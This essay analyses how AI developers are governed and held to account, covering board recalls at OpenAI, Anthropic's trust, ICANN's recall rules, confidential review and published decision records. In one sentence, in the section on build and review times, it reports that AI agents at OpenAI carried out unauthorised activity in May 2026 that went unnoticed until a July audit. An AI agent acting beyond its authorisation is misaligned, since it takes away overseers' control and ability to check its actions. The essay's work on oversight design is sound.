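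On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and explained little else. Helen Toner, one of the four, later wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. VentureBeat quoted her denying that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work.

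Altman returned five days after the directors dismissed him. The directors had legal authority throughout, but no practical way to run the company without its staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four who had voted to dismiss him, also signed. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed along with the company. If the directors had refused, they would have kept control of an organisation with almost no staff, while Microsoft built the same technology with the people who had left.

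Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI's new leadership had commissioned the review, so the directors who left might have preferred a different reviewer. Still, a hearing and a fuller public explanation would have made their decision easier to defend.

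OpenAI's employees in effect recalled the board that oversaw their employer. No rule gave them this power, and they had a great deal of money at stake.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a new company, OpenAI Group, and can appoint and remove the company's directors. The company's board oversees its chief executive. Other investors hold most of the shares but don't choose the directors. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, although the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take them to court if they neglect the charity's purpose.

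This chain of command is clear on paper, but when the new structure took effect, every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board. The company's directors therefore held all but one of the seats on the board that could dismiss them. The other seat belonged to Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The reorganisation also left in place the cause of the 2023 reversal, which was employees' ability to threaten to leave together.

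### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic separates directors further from the people who choose them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

The other three directors depend on the founders for their seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that majority, so four founders who agree can fill all three seats.

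According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the company's board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined. The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trust had lost its majority by leaving a seat empty. A rule requiring the trust to fill vacancies within, say, 60 days would prevent this.

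Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that they do so by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, so management hears about candidates in advance. The original terms also required trustees to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the arrangement as the company's lawyers.

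A one-year term makes non-renewal almost as quick as removal at will, but the trustee's colleagues decide whether to renew. This protects a trustee from an angry chief executive. It doesn't help if the trustees all drift in the same direction, because no outsider votes.

Of the five founding trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remains. The terms of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson ended in January 2026, CIOL reported. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, is also a trustee. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in July (NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*). The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

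Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left later that year to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. There is no sign that he favoured the company as a trustee. But although trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, this rule protects their independence less if they can work there within months. Doctors on drug committees face a similar temptation. A two-year ban on working for the company after leaving would help, although it might put off some good candidates.

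Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust itself. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 announcement, the company called the arrangement an experiment and explained that it had included "failsafe" provisions in case the experiment went wrong. Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
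- A supermajority of stockholders agrees, without the trustees. The required share grows over time.

The trust can now elect a majority, so under these terms only the stockholder routes remain. Before the share sale, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to the last of these. If the supermajority is easy to assemble, the trustees oversee the company only as long as its stockholders approve.

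Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees are to receive a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters. If his reading is correct, Anthropic has written into its rules roughly the power that OpenAI's employees improvised in 2023, and the people the trust is supposed to oversee can overrule it.

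This is defensible, because five trustees who answer to nobody could make a serious mistake, and founders and employees know the company well and may care about its mission more than outside investors do. But someone with less to gain, such as a court or an attorney general, could hold the failsafe instead. As of 2023, only the company and large, long-standing stockholders could sue to enforce the trust, so a hospital harmed by a model could not.

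The balance will shift again when most of the founders have left. Their special share will then disappear, and the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Staggering protects the directors from a hostile buyer. It might also protect them from the trust, because Delaware law allows directors with staggered terms to be removed only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

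### Resigning together

Members of a board that can only advise a company can still resign in protest, as nine members of Axon's ethics board did in 2022. Most of the board had voted against even a small police trial of a Taser-equipped drone. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools. It paused the project after the resignations.

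The resignations worked, since the company gave up, at least for a time, something its chief executive had publicly promised. But members can resign only once. Later in 2022, Axon created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, as Schuett and colleagues note. Axon therefore ended the year with less oversight than it had at the start. A mass resignation also depends on publicity, so it may achieve little if the dispute is about a secret test result that departing members can't discuss.

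A mandate could make resignation more effective. If a majority of members resign within a month over the same decision, it could require the company to publish their reasons and hold back the product until it has filled their seats. This would give the company a reason to listen to members earlier, but members could also abuse the rule to win an argument they had lost.

### ICANN's recall rules

ICANN, whose user groups develop most of its policy, also lets those groups dismiss its directors without proving any fault. Five groups hold the power. Three of them represent organisations that deal with internet names and numbers, one represents ordinary internet users and one represents governments. The votes needed depend on who chose the director:

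| Whom the groups want to remove | Votes needed |
| --- | --- |
| One of the eight directors chosen by a nominating committee | Three of the five groups in favour, and no more than one against |
| One of the seven directors chosen by a single group | Three-quarters of that group |
| All the directors except the chief executive | Four of the five groups in favour |

These thresholds make it hard for a single interest to capture the board. The companies that sell domain names can't remove a director on their own, because they are only part of one group. Directors can respond before the final vote. If the groups remove the whole board, an interim board they have chosen takes over until they can replace it properly.

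The groups have apparently never used these powers since gaining them in 2016. That could mean the threat works, or that three or four such different groups can't be brought to agree. The rules also work only because ICANN can draw up a fairly good list of the people who depend on it, and those people were already organised. There is no comparable list of the people a frontier model might harm.

### A blocked model

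Suppose a board with power over a developer blocks the release of a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software and would earn billions of dollars. The investors want to sell it to everyone. The employees would rather limit it to a few hundred vetted customers, but they have seen what the model can do and would prefer a block to a full release. The public wants the block to stay. If the block is lifted, the public would prefer a full release to a limited one, because a limited release leaves ordinary hospitals without a tool that attackers may soon copy.

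| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Full release | Limited release | Block |
| Employees | Limited release | Block | Full release |
| Public | Block | Full release | Limited release |

Suppose any two of these groups can recall the board. Whatever the board decides, some pair will have a reason to recall it. The investors and employees both prefer a limited release to the block, so they recall the board and appoint one that will allow a limited release. The investors and the public both prefer a full release to a limited one, so they recall that board. The employees and the public both prefer a block to a full release, so they recall the next board, and the model is blocked again. If recall instead requires all three groups to agree, they will never recall a board over this model, because each outcome is one group's first choice.

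A recall rule that depends on whether groups like the outcome therefore needs a single constituency. Investors are a poor choice because they would lose money if the board blocked a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm if it allowed one. Employees understand the model best and may be the first to notice if a board is approving dangerous models. But many own shares, and OpenAI's employees showed how quickly staff can act against a board. The public has the best claim because it bears most of the risk, but it can't easily follow a dispute about test results.

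A representative chamber with its own advisers could act for the public in recalling board members. If the chamber has 30 members who are drawn at random and vote as the public would, and recall needs a two-thirds vote, a recall that 80 per cent of the public supports will pass about 97 per cent of the time. One with 60 per cent support will pass about 29 per cent of the time. The two-thirds threshold therefore protects the board from narrow or passing majorities. Investors and employees should be able to present their case to the chamber.

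The grounds for dismissal should depend on what the board was supposed to do. If its mandate set a limit and fair tests showed that the model exceeded it, the board was only applying the limit, and nobody should be able to recall its members for that. People who dislike the result should ask the legislature or the chamber to change the limit. If the mandate instead told the board to prevent "unacceptable risk", the members had to choose how much danger other people should accept, and the chamber should be able to dismiss them because it disagrees with their choice. This kind of recall power removes one of the reasons for barring the body from making policy.

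Bribery, a hidden conflict of interest and repeated absence are reasonable grounds for removal under either kind of mandate. Acting beyond the mandate should also be grounds for removal, with two safeguards. First, an independent panel or court, rather than the developer or the chamber, should decide whether the members exceeded their mandate. Second, members shouldn't be removed for a single honest mistake, because members who might lose their seats for misreading an unclear clause will avoid blocking anything. A court can cancel the decision the first time, and the members should lose their seats only if they ignore the ruling or knowingly exceed the mandate in the same way again.

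Members who fail to use their powers should face the same risk of removal. Otherwise, a member could lose a seat for blocking a model too eagerly but not for leaving the test results unread. The law that created the audit regulator sensibly made it a ground for dismissal to fail, without reasonable justification, to enforce the rules.

Finally, recalling members shouldn't automatically lift their block on a model's release. If it did, investors could spend heavily on a recall campaign to get a few weeks of sales before new members arrived. The block should stay in force until the replacements have reviewed the evidence, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days so that an empty board can't block the release permanently.

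## Holding a body to account for its decisions

Before a chamber dismisses members, or a court rules that they exceeded their mandate, it has to find out what they decided and why. Otherwise members may lose their seats because of a rumour, or keep them for years despite careless work.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability. People are accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can question them and pass judgment, and they may then face consequences. The forum might be a legislature, a court or a professional body. A board committee that publishes an annual report meets only part of the definition if nobody can question its members. Dismissing members is the harshest consequence, but a forum could also cancel a governing body's decision, order the body to reconsider it, or take away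 one of the body's powers.

Accountability differs from control. An official who phones a committee's chair and gets a model delayed has controlled the decision, but neither of them has explained it to anyone. A court that reviews the decision a year later can demand an explanation but can't prevent harm done in the meantime. The committee's members don't control outcomes either, because whether somebody uses a released model to shut down a hospital also depends on the attackers, the hospital's defences and luck.

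Luck makes outcomes a poor guide to whether members did their job well. Suppose a careful body releases 50 models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a careless body releases 50 with a 1 in 100 chance each. The careful body has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one disaster, and the careless body has about a 60 per cent chance of none. A forum that judged members only by whether a disaster occurred would sometimes dismiss careful members and, more often than not, keep careless ones.

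Members who expect to be punished for bad outcomes will also change how they work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An AI governing body could similarly protect its record by barring every model that was hard to assess. The paper recommends that reviewers instead check whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics.

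### Checking a decision or making it again

A reviewer can check whether a body followed its mandate, or can decide the case again, which lawyers call merits review.

American courts mostly limit themselves to checking agencies' decisions. In 1981 the US road safety agency withdrew a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that owners could easily detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency should have explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court left that choice to the agency and sent the matter back. In 1984 the transport secretary issued a new rule, which would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Officials who answered to an elected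 president therefore still made the policy. However, an agency in this position can sometimes make the same decision again and give better reasons.

Merits review can shift policymaking from a body to the tribunal that reviews its decisions. Suppose a mandate requires a body to prevent "unacceptable risk", and its members bar a model because they put the chance of a serious attack at 1 in 500 and will tolerate at most 1 in 1,000. The developer appeals to a tribunal whose members agree with the estimate but would tolerate 1 in 200, so they lift the bar. Every other developer with a barred model then appeals. The body's members soon stop barring models that the tribunal would release, and 1 in 200 becomes the standard for the whole industry. The people at risk can't replace the tribunal's members any more easily than the body's. If only developers can appeal, the tribunal's rulings can only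 loosen the standard.

Letting a tribunal decide a case again does much less harm when the mandate is precise. If the legislature had set the limit at 1 in 1,000, the tribunal could correct a bad estimate but would have no reason to apply its own view of what is tolerable.

Australia's former Administrative Appeals Tribunal could decide many government cases afresh, and in 1979 a court told it to look for the "correct or preferable" decision. A decision can be correct if the law settles the answer, and otherwise it can only be preferable. Later that year the tribunal's president, Gerard Brennan, concluded that the tribunal should ordinarily apply a minister's lawful policy, partly because ministers answer to parliament and the tribunal doesn't. A tribunal for AI could similarly decide questions of measurement afresh, apply any limit a legitimate principal had set, and send the case to that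 principal if it had set none.

### The instruments and the problem of secrecy

Published reasons let outsiders compare a decision with the body's mandate. Because Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions, for example, outsiders can argue about whether it has drifted from its mandate. But members may write their reasons to suit a conclusion they reached on other grounds. Dissents help because a member who lost the vote has a strong motive to identify the weak step in the majority's argument. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. If an AI body published names, developers would also learn which members to court, so it might publish the dissent but give the dissenter's name only to its reviewers.

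A decision record contains things that the stated reasons tend to leave out, such as options the members rejected and people who contacted them. An auditor of the body samples these records and looks for patterns that no single case would reveal. Britain's National Audit Act 1983 sets a sensible limit on this kind of work. The national auditor may examine whether departments spend money economically, efficiently and effectively, but may not question the merits of their policy objectives. The White House Accord requires auditors to examine developers but has no equivalent for the board committees.

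Budget review gives legislators or directors a regular occasion to question the body's members, even in a year without scandals. Cutting the budget is a clumsy way to punish members, because they keep their seats while the public gets fewer tests. An appeal can correct a single decision within days. A court usually takes much longer, but it can settle what the body's mandate means.

Secrecy weakens all of these instruments. A body can't publish a working attack on hospital computers to prove that it was right to bar a model, and developers will object to publishing how they train their models. A reviewer with a security clearance and no tie to the developer or the body could partly make up for this by examining all the evidence and publishing conclusions without the sensitive material.

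| Instrument | What secrecy prevents | What a confidential reviewer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published reasons | Members can't describe the attack that worried them | Confirm that the public version matches the full one |
| Dissents | The dissenter can't cite the result that the majority ignored | Report whether the majority answered the objection |
| Decision records | Outsiders can't read test logs or trade secrets | Read complete records, including those of models the body released |
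| Audit of the body | An ordinary auditor sees only the harmless cases | Draw a random sample from all cases |
| Budget review | Legislators see one total for classified testing | Check which tests the money paid for |
| Appeal | A patients' group can't answer evidence it hasn't seen | Argue the group's case with access to the evidence |
| Court review | A judge may have to rule on an incomplete file | Brief the judge in a closed hearing |

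Britain has used something like this in court since the late 1990s. In some national security cases, a lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Once advocates have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they are helping, who might have an innocent explanation. An advocate for hospitals likewise couldn't ask a hospital's engineers whether the attack would work on their systems, so she would need her own engineers with security clearance.

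A confidential reviewer could also become too friendly with the body, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Fixed terms, appointment by the legislature, and a right to announce publicly that the reviewer and the body disagree would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also let the body classify a record's contents but never its existence, and would require it to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds. The time limit matters most for trade secrets, since a training method may be common knowledge two years later.

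### Names, numbers and tested stops

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, asks AI developers, and those who fund, regulate or use their systems, to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer must contain four things:

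- the name of the person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that this hasn't happened

A description of a committee would not be enough, because it names no one, and nor would a promise that a board "can halt a release", because it doesn't show that the board has ever stopped one. Frequent stops could mean that the supervisor is alert or that the developer's earlier checks are poor, so Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge.

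The first of three proposed measures is for the organisation to record every consequential decision, and name the person responsible for it, before acting. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary of who was responsible for each decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior employees can object safely, but the name of anyone who overrides a warning would be public.

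Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisory team inside each developer, with the same access as an employee. All participating developers would pay for this supervision through a pooled fund. The team could stop actions on a short published list: training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated level of capability, and AI agents working outside a closed test environment. The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviews of the team's decisions not to act. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

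Finally, developers would publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had fixed in advance. They would also publish a rule about what must be finished before the next step. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Such delays matter more as the time between models shrinks.

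Much of this would help a forum hold members to account without making their decisions for them. The exception is the rule about what must be finished. If it requires a review to resolve every serious doubt before the next training run, it could slow the whole industry, and whoever writes it decides how much delay to accept for how much safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that rules move discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger. For now they ask only for publication, which a developer can do alone, and leave the binding stop to a later contract and then a law. They accept that a record that can't lead to any consequence provides an explanation but not accountability.

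The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its abstract suggests. Its appendix lists fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee and the jury to aircraft black boxes and a Talmudic rule that a unanimous guilty verdict acquits. The paper uses its own selection of examples, ranks them by estimated familiarity, and tags each with the question or measure it illustrates. According to the abstract, this coding found that almost every mechanism began as one rule, adopted by one party without waiting for the rest. But the table has no column for how a mechanism began, so readers can't check the claim. Some entries seem to contradict it. American and Soviet missile inspections began with a treaty between the two countries, and the bank capital rules in the table came from an international committee.

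The appendix calls its fifty examples "purely illustrative". They can show that many societies have had somebody check powerful people's decisions, and suggest ways to do it, but not how often such checks work, because nobody drew the sample systematically or counted the mechanisms that failed and disappeared. Only six of the examples are tagged for the two durations, the measure the authors consider most important. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if developers adopted the idea.

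The proposal also applies its standard to the people who would judge the answers. A new body of five to seven members would publish its funding and its mistakes each year, take no more than 20 per cent of its money from any one contributor, and dissolve if nobody had taken part after two years. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member, so outsiders would have no vote, as with Anthropic's trustees. That seems tolerable because the body could only publish opinions.

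### What developers have put in writing

Developers' own safety frameworks are one place to look for answers to these questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies for the research organisation SaferAI. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of two researchers first scored each criterion, and two others reviewed the results. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

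OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent for oversight by a board committee, Anthropic scored 25, and the other nine companies scored 10 or less. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse management's decisions, and Naver's gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. Anthropic's board receives reports and approves the framework but had no designated risk committee. For oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75 per cent because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10, and the other ten companies scored zero.

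These figures measure what companies published. A company whose committee is made up of the chief executive's friends could score 90 per cent, while one with strict but unpublished controls could score zero. The scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check them.

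Other results matter more for accountability. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without that definition a reviewer can't tell whether a committee kept to the limit. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year but restricted them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This keeps reviewers out of policy, but they check compliance with procedures that Anthropic wrote. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to keep those frameworks vague.

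The scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the unconditional pause. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic at least explained that change at length. Google DeepMind had earlier replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know whom to call to a hearing. xAI had changed many promises from "would" to "may". Neither company gave a clear justification. The Accord of September 2026 could make the most difference at xAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia, four of its six signatories, because each scored 10 per cent or less on board committees.

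Other assessments are also discouraging. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that external reviews were far from independent and that it was unclear who at Meta had the authority to decide. In the summer 2026 edition, which also covers subjects such as current harms, none of nine companies earned better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

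### Who reports to whom

A board can't account for a risk it never heard about. Suppose a tester's warning has to pass through three managers, each of whom passes it on 80 per cent of the time. The board will hear about half of all warnings. If testers could also write to the board directly, and did so for half of the warnings that managers failed to pass on, the board would hear about three-quarters.

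In 2024, OpenAI's board was supposed to check the chief executive using information from people he had chosen, according to Caputo (2024) in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which chose what to send to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, they rotated every year, and OpenAI's framework did not protect them from dismissal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

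Caputo would give both groups some of the protections of an independent government agency. The board would ratify appointments, members would be protected from removal, and the company would set aside money for the groups' work that didn't depend on its growth. Both groups would report directly to the board. He concedes that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards useful products, and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

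His model has since lost much of its legal standing in government. One of his two examples of an independent agency was the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss at will because of a court ruling. The ruling doesn't stop a company from protecting its own staff. The proposal also fits well with keeping a safety office out of policy, because an office that reports findings needs protection for reporting honestly but no power to decide how much risk to accept. The proposal would still depend on the company's directors, and OpenAI's directors lost to its employees in 2023.

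Staff at CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, reportedly now have an informal reporting line to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

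The centre was already hard to question. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it on an acting basis. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August Congress began asking why. AP does not link the halt in publication to the new reporting line, which seems to have come later.

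A president may lawfully supervise the centre, and voters can hold him responsible for what it does, so a formal line to the White House might even improve accountability. An informal line reduces it, because Congress won't know whom to question if a finding about a model becomes milder after an unrecorded conversation. The centre could largely fix this by sending its findings to the White House, the Commerce Secretary and the relevant congressional committees on the same day, and by recording any request to change them.

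### A record of one release

Suppose a legislature has told an agency to bar any model that may be able to complete more than 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The top of the margin of error counts, as in the earlier clause on biological weapons. The agency may replace leaked tasks but must refer other questions to the legislature. Its members vote four to one to release a model, and their record looks like this:

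| Entry | What the members wrote | What a reviewer should make of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner and date | The chair signed on 10 March, a day before the release | In order |
| Limit | No more than 60 per cent, including the margin of error | The legislature's choice |
| First result | 228 of 400 tasks, or 57 per cent, give or take 4 points | The agency must bar the model |
| Changes to the test | "We left out 40 tasks on outdated software, which few companies use" | Policy |
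| Second result | 194 of 360 tasks, or 54 per cent, give or take 4 points | Within the limit only because of the change |
| Other reasons | "A rival will release a similar model next month" | Policy |
| Conditions | Banks get the model two weeks before anyone else | Policy |
| Challenge | A tester objected on 6 March. The chair replied that a new test would take too long | The members had a warning and didn't answer it |
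| Contacts | The developer's chief executive phoned twice | Proves nothing, but worth a question |
| Referrals | None | The members kept the legislature's questions for themselves |

The change to the test does the most damage, although it looks technical. Many hospitals run old software, so by leaving out the tasks that involve it, the members decided that attacks on hospitals mattered less than attacks on companies with newer systems. If the 40 tasks had leaked, replacing them would have been an administrative decision. In the sentence about the rival, the members accept more danger because of competition, and by giving banks a head start, they put one group's safety before another's. A reviewer can test the record by crossing out everything that comes from neither the mandate nor the evidence. That leaves a score of 57 per cent with a margin that reaches 61, so the agency must bar the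 model.

A court that only checks decisions would cancel the release and send the case back. It wouldn't need to decide whether old software matters, because the legislature can decide that. If the mandate had told the agency to prevent "unacceptable risk", the same entries would not break any rule, and a reviewer could say that the members had made policy but not that they had exceeded their powers.

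The public summary that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would tell readers little more than that the chair was responsible for the decision, that somebody challenged it and that the agency released the model. The summary should also state which limit the members applied, whether they changed the test, and whether they considered anything outside the mandate, none of which would help an attacker.

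Members who know a reviewer will read the record may leave out the sentence about the rival. The first result would be harder for them to hide if the testers kept the original logs, with the time of each run, and sent the reviewer a copy before the vote.
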